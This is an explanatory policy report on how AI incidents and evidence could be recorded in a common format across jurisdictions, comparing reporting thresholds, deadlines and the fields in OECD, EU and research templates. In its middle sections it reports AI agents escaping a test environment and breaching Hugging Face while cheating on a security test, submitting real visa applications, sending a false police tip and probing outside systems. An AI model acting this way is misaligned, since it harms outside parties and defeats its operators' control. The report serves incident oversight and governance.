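# Common formats for recording AI incidents and evidence across legal systems

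## What a common evidence format is and what it has to do

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Companies, regulators and volunteer-run databases all record these events, mostly in their own formats. A common evidence format is an agreed way to record what happened and attach supporting evidence, so that an authority in one country can read, check and use a record made in another. The OECD, on its page *AI Incidents*, calls for reporting that works across borders so that policymakers can learn from incidents worldwide.

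The difficulty arises as soon as a system crosses borders. Suppose a developer in one country trains a language model. A company in a second country pays for access to the model and uses it to build DoseHelp, an app that answers questions about medicines. A parent in a third country asks DoseHelp how much of a drug to give a child and follows the advice. The dose is ten times too high, and the child ends up in hospital.

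Each party has different evidence about the incident. The developer knows which version of the model was running, and may know that this version is bad at converting units, but may never see the conversation. The app company has the conversation and the standing instructions it gave the model. The hospital has a blood test and the parent's word that the number came from an app. If all three report, one authority receives a report of a weakness in a model, another a customer complaint and a third an accidental poisoning. Even an official who had all three reports might not realise that they concern the same child.

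*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for raising the alarm internationally and found the same split. In one class of cases, the developer could see the dangerous event but not the harm, which happened outside its systems. Victims do not reliably supply the missing information either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products in which people told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The parent would most likely complain to DoseHelp, so what any authority learned would depend heavily on what DoseHelp passed on.

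### Notification, report, evidence record, finding

People say "incident report" for four things that differ in who writes them, when, and how far a reader can rely on them.

A notification is the first alert. The day after the complaint, DoseHelp tells its regulator that a child is in hospital, that it has switched off answers about doses and that it will send more details. The incident report is a fuller account in a set form, giving dates, versions, the kind of harm and an initial view of the cause. The company will usually revise it. Wei and Heim think reporting in two stages may suit severe incidents, because officials can decide early whether to step in while the company still has time to investigate. Some fields can only be guessed at on the first day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of users harmed as an example,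 and suggests making such fields optional or leaving them for a follow-up.

The evidence record is the underlying material: the saved conversation, the model's version number, the app's instructions and the blood test, each with data showing where it came from. A finding is a conclusion that somebody draws from that material, for instance that a unit error in the model contributed to the overdose. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, separates the two in its reports. According to its *About investigation reports*, final reports normally describe the occurrence, then the evidence, then the reasoning from evidence to findings, and finally the findings. This separation matters across borders because a foreign authority can use the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

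Usage in AI policy is looser. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority, which combines the first two documents. The slides more usefully distinguish reporting from information sharing and incident response. Reporting goes one way, typically from industry to an authority, after the event and within a deadline. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, and incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The presenters warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond, and a better form would not supply that capacity either.

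### Schema, taxonomy and file format

DoseHelp's report, cut down to six fields, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | DH-0412 |
| Date of event | 2026-03-04 |
| System and version | DoseHelp 2.3, running model M-7 |
| What happened | App recommended ten times the correct dose |
| Type of harm | Physical injury |
| Severity | Serious |

The schema is the left-hand column plus the rules behind it. Those rules might require dates in year, month, day order, allow only "minor" or "serious" under severity, and make the version mandatory. "Physical injury" comes from a taxonomy, an agreed set of categories that might also include financial loss, damage to property and violation of rights. The file format is separate from both, since the same six entries could be stored in a spreadsheet or in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with no change of meaning.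 Two authorities can therefore both use JSON but have different fields, rules and categories.

Where schemas differ, the two sides can draw up a crosswalk, a table that translates the fields and categories of one into those of the other. Crosswalks lose information, often in only one direction. If the health ministry in the child's country grades severity from 1 to 5 and DoseHelp uses only "minor" and "serious", the ministry's records are easy to convert, with grades 1 and 2 becoming "minor" and the rest "serious". But a DoseHelp record marked "serious" could be a 3, 4 or 5 on the ministry's scale, and no table can determine which.

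Companies sometimes measure different things. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude. Gomez and colleagues point out that the two measures overlap but are not the same, so nobody can add the figures together or use them to compare the companies.

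A common format does not require everyone to use the same categories for everything. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. A definition of "incident" determines who has to report, so conflicting definitions cause friction and governments must eventually reconcile them. Several taxonomies can coexist in one database, because one sorts incidents by cause and another by harm. This seems right, provided each record names the taxonomy used for its entries.

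### Four levels at which an exchange can fail

Even a properly completed record may never reach anyone who can use it. The European Interoperability Framework, the EU's guidance on making public administrations' systems work together, divides this problem into four levels, which the European Commission's *Interoperability layers* describes.

Legal interoperability means that bodies under different laws can work together. It fails if DoseHelp's regulator would break its own privacy law by sending the conversation abroad. The Commission adds that information should keep its legal value when it crosses a border. A log that reaches a foreign prosecutor lawfully is of little use to them if their court will not admit it.

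The organisational level concerns who does what. Even if the regulator is free to send the record, it may sit in a general inbox because no office in the child's country is responsible for receiving it. The usual remedies are a memorandum of understanding, a named contact and a written procedure for escalation.

Semantic interoperability means that data keeps its meaning when it is exchanged, or in the Commission's phrase, "what is sent is what is understood". DoseHelp marked the case "serious" because the child needed hospital care. If the ministry reserves that word for life-threatening injuries, it will misread the record. The framework also includes the exact format of data under semantic interoperability, so confusing 4 March with 3 April is a semantic error too.

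The technical level covers the connections between systems. In this example, it fails when the ministry's old software cannot open the encrypted file. This is probably the least dangerous of the four failures, because someone notices at once and calls about it. If someone misreads "serious", the database entry still looks correct, but the total at the end of the year is wrong.

The EU's Interoperable Europe Act, whose text EU Monitor reproduces, now names all four levels in its definition of cross-border interoperability. The framework dates from 2017 and is under revision. The *Next Generation EIF Blueprint* (2025), a draft from a European Commission expert group, keeps the four levels but says the 2017 version can be too generic for practitioners. As of May 2026, a call for evidence on the new version was still to come, according to the European Commission's *Highlights from the fourth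 Interoperable Europe Board meeting* (2026). A larger limitation for AI incidents is that the framework was written for countries that share a legislature and a high court. The EU has no common legislature with, say, the United States or Japan that could settle the legal level, so governments would have to negotiate it.

### What people do with a report

The fields that belong in the schema depend on what the reader wants to use the reports for, and there is no consensus on that. Sidhu and colleagues trace much of the variation among existing forms to disagreement about what reports are for. The main uses are to warn others, learn causes, enforce the law and compensate victims.

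A warning has to go out quickly, even if it might turn out to be wrong. Other companies that run model M-7 need its name and version, the kind of question that triggers the error, and a way to avoid it, but not the child's name. In drug safety, this kind of early warning is called a signal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* describes it as a hypothesis that justifies further assessment, typically drawn from more than one report, and stresses that it does not establish a direct causal link.

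Learning from incidents takes more detail and more patience. An investigator needs to know the sequence of events, the settings, and which safeguards failed and which worked. Events that harmed nobody are also valuable, and there are many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Learning also requires a higher standard of proof. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident, its consequences or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred or been as serious, where "probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more.

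To award compensation, a court has to decide the narrower question of whether this product injured this person, and how much the injury cost. It needs the victim's identity, medical records and losses, which an investigator could mostly do without. Its standard of proof is also lower. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that Australian civil proceedings require a probability of more than 50%, while the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) requires more than 66% for factors close to the accident.

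So the same evidence can produce opposite answers. Imagine that everyone who studies the DoseHelp file is 60% sure the app's advice caused the overdose, the doubt being that the parent may have misread a measuring spoon. A civil judge could find for the family. An investigator on the ATSB's standard could not call the advice a contributing factor, and might list it under "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB cautions that this label often means only that the evidence was insufficient. A lawyer abroad who saw the label without the standard behind it could easily take it for an acquittal. (Real investigators can rarely put a number on such things, as the ATSB also says, and the percentages are a guide to the words.)

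For more distant causes, by contrast, an investigator may accept a factor that a civil court would reject. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that its investigators judge each factor by its relation to the next link in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge it by its relation to the accident itself. Suppose each of three links is 70% likely if the one before it holds: a test that the developer skipped let the unit error through, the error produced the advice, and the advice caused the overdose. Every link meets the investigator's standard, but the likelihood that the skipped test led to the overdose is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is too low for the civil court.

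Enforcement also requires fields for which duty the company owed, what its staff knew and on what date. The standard of proof depends on the type of case. In common-law countries, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is stricter than the ATSB's "probable". Using the evidence for enforcement can hinder learning, but it may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

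Still, the goals of learning and enforcement conflict. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely serve both, since people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, blames this fear for companies' reluctance to write incidents down. He has no measurements to support this explanation, though he has discussed the problem with more people than most have. Eight years after he started, McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that the network of shared incident data he hoped for has not appeared.

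One form for all four uses therefore seems unlikely to work well. Separate reports for each reader, all based on one evidence record, look more workable, and Hoefer also expects one body of facts to help testers, standards bodies, insurers and courts. This does not remove the companies' fear, because the evidence record is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to see.

### What it means to verify a record

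Verification here means that a second party can check whether a record is authentic, whether it is complete enough and whether the reader has interpreted it correctly. The second party need not agree with the finding or repeat the investigation.

Authenticity is the narrowest check. The ministry uses it to confirm that the conversation log came from DoseHelp's servers and that nobody has altered it since. An authentic log can still contain false information, for example if the parent typed the wrong weight for the child.

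Whether a record is complete enough depends on its use. A log that lacks the parent's first message may be enough for a warning but useless for finding the cause. It is also hard for one company to check completeness alone, because its records can only contain what it could see. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found in a study of generative AI cloud services that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. To test whether DoseHelp's file is complete, the ministry would want to compare it with the hospital's.

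To check interpretation, the ministry has to know what DoseHelp meant by "serious", which taxonomy "physical injury" came from, and what standard of proof applied to any finding. The record can include all of this in a few extra fields or a reference to the schema. The meaning of "serious" is the difficult one, because DoseHelp probably took the word from whichever law required it to report.

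## Which events must be reported, and how soon

In the EU, that law would be the AI Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A tenfold overdose that puts a child in hospital plausibly counts as serious harm to health. The other three outcomes are more open to argument, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act describes many of these terms vaguely or leaves them undefined.

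A reporting threshold is a legal definition that determines whether a company has to report an event. The table compares the main thresholds that apply now or will apply from early 2027.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not covered |
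| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not covered |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious incident | Providers that signed the Code | As under Article 55 | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Signatories consider them when assessing risk, but need not report them |
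| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | California Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from early 2027) | Essentially California's definition | Developer of a frontier model | State authorities | 72 hours | As in California |
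| US federal key practices (voluntary) | Control incident | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents | Federal agencies | None that binds | Defined separately, with channels for sharing them |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Operator of the affected network | Provincial cyberspace office, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Not covered |

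General-purpose models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most powerful models on the EU market. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to track and report serious incidents but does not set a number of days. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can choose to sign, does. The Code also mentions near misses, which the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, counts three places where the Code uses the term. Within the company, near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and they inform its search for new risks.

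California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of critical safety incident, the first three of which require that someone has already been harmed. The first is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or injury. The second is harm caused by a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a developer losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

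New York adopted this definition when it amended its act. Its earlier definition had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, Illinois uses essentially the same wording, and no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition. A shorter deadline makes little difference for events outside the definition.

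The US federal definition starts from the agent's behaviour. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits or safeguards set by its operator. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies do not treat a hacker's hidden instructions as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

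Hoefer describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. This looks like a control incident, but it is hard to see which of the EU's four harms it caused.

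China sets a much shorter deadline, although its rule covers cybersecurity in general rather than AI specifically. Under national measures in force since November 2025, a network operator has four hours to report an incident above a set grade, such as one that exposes the personal data of more than a million people. The duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, so if a developer's agent broke into another company's servers, that company might have to report it, but the developer generally would not.

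### When Article 73 starts to apply

Article 73 is the EU duty most likely to apply to DoseHelp. Its start date is confusing because the EU amended the Act in July 2026, after the European Commission had announced that the rules would apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety law, a group that might include a medical app.

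The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably binds almost nobody yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates from the Act, unless their design later changes significantly.

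The regulation also changes who receives some of the reports. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the report generally goes to the AI Office. The office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The same applies to systems that are part of very large online platforms. DoseHelp runs on another company's model, so its reports would go to a national authority.

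Companies do not yet have settled guidance on this reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) was open for comment until 7 November 2025, and it is unclear whether a final version has followed. The first aim the draft lists for the duty is early warning, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. That aim is hard to reconcile with a threshold that requires harm to have already happened.

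### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They had left a closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, in what Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes as tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to the summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data.

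This is a control incident on almost any reading of the US guidance. OpenAI had told the models to solve security problems, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. For Hugging Face, it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The three agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. One event can be both, and in this case different companies would hold the evidence for each.

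The OECD's definition gives a similar result. It lists roughly the same harms as the EU's but omits most of the qualifying adjectives, so any injury counts and a disruption of critical infrastructure need not be serious or irreversible. The monitor's explanation treats the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as a harm that the malfunction directly caused, but software wrote that explanation and it does not represent the OECD's official view. It is debatable whether a site for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure.

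GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the mandatory threshold. Nobody died or was injured, so the tests for stolen weights and loss of control were not met. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic risk" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and the breach caused nothing on that scale. The remaining test, deception, would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An escape during a security evaluation might fail any of these conditions. New York and Illinois would presumably reach the same answer under their versions of the law.

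EU law is less clear, partly because it is uncertain whether the breach was a serious incident at all. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, since it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. The Code's separate deadline for such breaches also suggests that they count. The answer may depend largely on whether a compromised production system counts as serious harm to property, a phrase the Act does not explain.

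The other question is whether the Act applied to the models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, also points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a product available in Europe, and that its provider already has duties under the Act.

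Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Their view of the breach seems the better one, if a released model really took part. But the result is uncomfortable, because the duty to report would then depend on which models OpenAI happened to include in the test. The AI Office might receive no report of an identical escape by an unreleased model alone.

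OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so nobody has had to decide the point. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews' account that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. A request for information does not amount to a finding that OpenAI broke the law, or even that the breach was a serious incident.

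Other cases suggest that companies read the threshold narrowly when it suits them. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The article says OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis wrote ten days earlier that OpenAI had filed a report on that website, but the later account, which also lists what OpenAI did report, looks more reliable. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" fairly restrictively. So far there is little sign that companies report too much, even though the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

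### Four clocks

A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days is unclear unless the rule specifies what starts it. At least four dates matter: when the event occurred, when the company detected it, when the company confirmed what had happened, and when it notified someone.

In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer recounts that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Almost all of that time passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. No threshold in the table clearly required a report to a regulator. If a 15-day limit had applied and had run from detection, Anthropic would probably have met it, but the police would still have had the false tip in their files all summer. If the limit had run from the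 event, it would have expired before Anthropic knew about the tip.

Most laws start the reporting period at detection for this reason, which seems fair to the company. But a developer with poor monitoring detects fewer incidents and so has to report fewer. A regulator who sees only the time between detection and notification would consider that developer prompt.

Another problem is that companies like to finish investigating before they report. Article 73 limits this delay by requiring a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within the set number of days after becoming aware of the incident. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised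 and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end, according to Fischer and Presta.

A reporting deadline that runs only from confirmation may never start. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Such a deadline would not have started for the more serious allegation.

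Two companies can also correctly give different dates for the same event. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, but it could not have named OpenAI's models until OpenAI did. A shared record therefore needs all four dates, each tied to the organisation it applies to. An authority can then apply its own deadline to a foreign record, whichever date the sender's law uses. A single field for "date of incident" would make the Philadelphia case look like either a two-month cover-up or a response within days, depending on which date was entered.

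### Sharing a format while keeping different thresholds

The overdose is plainly a harm to health, so EU law would cover it if DoseHelp counted as high-risk. The US guidance would not cover it, because the app gave a wrong answer and no agent broke out of any limits. The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident under the US guidance, but EU lawyers struggle to fit it into a list of harms. Neither definition is simply stricter than the other, so countries could not settle the difference by agreeing on how severe an incident must be.

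California and the AI Office could still use the same record, because a threshold determines whether a company has to report an event, while a format determines how the report is laid out. The record would need to contain the facts that each legal test depends on. For the breach, these would include whether anyone was injured, whether the damage could be undone, who instructed the agents, whether the agents affected an outside party, whether each model was on the market and whether a test was under way. California could conclude from those entries that the event fell below its threshold, while the AI Office could open a file based on the same entries. Each could apply its own law without relying on OpenAI's interpretation.

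A format built around the legal label would not make this possible. If the main field were "Serious incident: yes or no", the answer would depend on the company's reading of one statute, and a foreign official would have to work out which statute. The label is still worth recording because it explains why the company filed, but the record should name the law next to it.

Governments may eventually have to reconcile their definitions, and a developer with three legal teams working out separate answers about the same weekend's events would no doubt welcome that. But this could take many years, and a shared record can be introduced before then.

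Different reporting thresholds make incident totals hard to compare. If two countries use an identical form, but one requires reports of harm and the other requires reports of control incidents, the first might receive four reports in a year and the second 60. Those totals would not show which country's AI systems are safer. Any count would have to state its threshold, and comparisons would be reliable only for events that both laws cover, such as an agent's escape that injures someone.

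A more serious limit is that a format can only transmit records that exist. If one country's law did not require a company to keep records, that country's authority has nothing to send when another country asks. GovAI points out that the public has learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that rogue agents breached, even though several jurisdictions already require reporting. So besides agreeing on a format, countries need developers to record more than the highest threshold requires.

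### Recording events below the threshold

Hoefer argues that records of near misses can help show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Enough of these records would indicate which safeguards catch problems, which failures recur, and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. GovAI would go further than recording and make it mandatory to report near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Including those incidents would remove the doubt about testing in the Hugging Face case.

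In November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An authority that receives reports of only serious incidents cannot work out the total number from its files. The companies can give a total only if they logged events that seemed minor at the time, and their totals can be compared only if they counted the same kinds of event.

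However, reporting near misses creates extra work and noise. Automated monitors already produce large volumes of alerts that people have to check, and Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to catch incidents without overwhelming staff as systems grow. To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a week, the monitors flag one task in 10,000, and one flag in 50 is a real near miss. That makes 1,000 flags and 20 near misses a week. If the developer forwards every flag, the regulator receives over 50,000 a year from one company and will soon stop reading them. If the developer forwards only the 20 near misses, it has to pay people to sort through the flags, and the regulator has to trust their judgement.

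Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of actions, but most people would call it one incident. Twenty visa applications spread across May and August could count as one incident, two or twenty. Without a common rule, a company that logs each action separately will look far more dangerous than a competitor that groups them.

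The federal definition of a near miss does little to limit the number of reports. Almost any agent with more access than it needs poses a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident, so each such set-up would qualify if the definition were read literally. The agencies leave a severity scale for incidents to future work. A narrower definition might be more practical at first, for example one that covers only cases where the last remaining safeguard stopped an agent's attempt to cross a limit. That would miss some useful cases, but staff could apply it quickly and two companies would have a fair chance of applying it the same way.

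The burden also depends heavily on what a company does with the record. Logging an event takes much less work than filing a legal notice with an authority, which lawyers will want to check. The EU Code already does roughly this, with a high threshold for reports and a lower one for what signatories take into account internally. A common format could cover both tiers. A company would report events that cross a legal threshold, keep short entries for minor ones, and send periodic totals of those entries. If an event that seemed minor in one country later turned out to matter in another, the entry would already exist in a form usable in both.

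This would leave the log with the company that has the most to lose from it. An authority would need some power to inspect the entries, or at least a sample of them, and companies would want to know what legal use it could make of them. The approach looks worth the effort for advanced agents, where a few large developers run most of the tests and already collect much of the data. It is much less clear that a firm the size of DoseHelp should log every answer a pharmacist might have worded differently.

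## The fields that existing AI incident forms ask for

The OECD, the European Commission and several groups of researchers have published lists of fields that a company can use to decide what to record in such a log. The lists agree fairly well on types of harm but much less on dates, versions and causes. An authority abroad would need those details to work out which event a report describes.

### How the OECD arrived at 29 criteria

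The OECD's common reporting framework is the most obvious candidate for a shared format because it is meant to let countries collect the same information while keeping their own laws. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal of product recalls, and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which tracks incidents in the news. It drew 88 candidate criteria from these, each roughly one field on a form, grouped them into eight dimensions and kept 29 of the criteria.

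| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected stakeholders |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Level of autonomy |
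| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken |

Ten of the 29 fields appear in at least three of the four sources. Perset and colleagues call the other 19 complementary because they add information the ten leave out, such as who submitted the report. Counting how often a field recurs favours what databases already collect, and a portal for product recalls has no reason to record training data. Technical detail was cut most heavily, with the dimensions for data and for the AI model going from a combined 25 candidate fields to four, three of which are tick-boxes with room for a short answer.

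Only seven of the criteria are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The OECD form's field for how the AI system relates to the incident has six set answers, from "direct cause" to "failure to comply with legal frameworks", plus "other". This field helps keep out irrelevant events. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) criticises AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, for listing smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI. Anyone entering that smog in the OECD form would have to explain how an AI system was related to it.

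### Matching two reports of one event

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation behind it are all optional. It is odd that the country is optional, since it is one of the ten criteria that recur across the sources. These fields are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to submit a report, and a parent, for example, may not know which version of an app was running. A short compulsory list also puts fewer people off. Perset and colleagues let other bodies that use the framework make more fields compulsory.

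The drawback is that two reports of one event may be impossible to match. Suppose the parent in the DoseHelp case and the developer of model M-7 each fill in only the seven compulsory fields. The parent titles the report "App gave my child ten times the right dose", ticks "direct cause", "physical" and "serious incident", and attaches a photo of the screen. The developer titles the report "Unit conversion errors in medical answers", ticks "contributing factor", "physical" and "serious hazard", and attaches test results. Nothing in the two records connects them, so anyone counting would count two events.

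Filling in the optional fields would be of limited help, because the parent can name only DoseHelp and the developer may be able to name only M-7. The app company can name both, so its report has to list the app and the model separately, with a version for each.

A reference to other reports would be even more reliable. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the receiving authority's reference number and for where else the company has already reported the incident and under which law. It has no field for the other authority's reference number, which would link the two reports directly. The OECD's 29 criteria include no reference number.

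### Five lists of fields compared

The Commission published a second form, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, in November 2025. Its fields follow the information that the EU's Code of Practice requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal reports that the Commission does not treat a report on a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing. The high-risk form has a similar disclaimer that filing it does not amount to a conclusion that the system failed, or that the report is complete or accurate. The person who files it must still affirm that it is correct to the best of their knowledge.

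Researchers have also proposed lists of fields. CSET's *AI Incidents* (2025), a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets out components for compulsory reporting. Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields for incident databases, and Sidhu and colleagues include a reporting template in their review of open problems. The table compares these proposals with the OECD form and the Commission's form for high-risk AI systems.

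| | OECD | EU high-risk form | CSET | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | First known occurrence | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start, end, duration | Date of incident | Start, detection, end |
| System | Name and version, organisations | Registration number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | System card, model card, datasheet | Name, version, technology, purpose, deployer, developer | Model name, version, intended and actual use, architecture |
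| Cause | Six set links, with tick-boxes for data and model | Open text, with root causes in the final report | Technical factors and other factors | Causes | Open text and a list of factors |
| Harm | Seven types, five grades of severity | Eight classes based on the AI Act | Seven types, seven severity factors | Eight types, severity | Seven types, economic damage |
| People affected | Eight groups, such as children or workers | Estimated number of users | Stakeholders, size of exposed population | Affected parties | Numbers of users and of non-users |
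| Corrective action | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation | Actions taken, further investigations, review of the risk assessment | Incident response | None | Known safeguards and mitigations |

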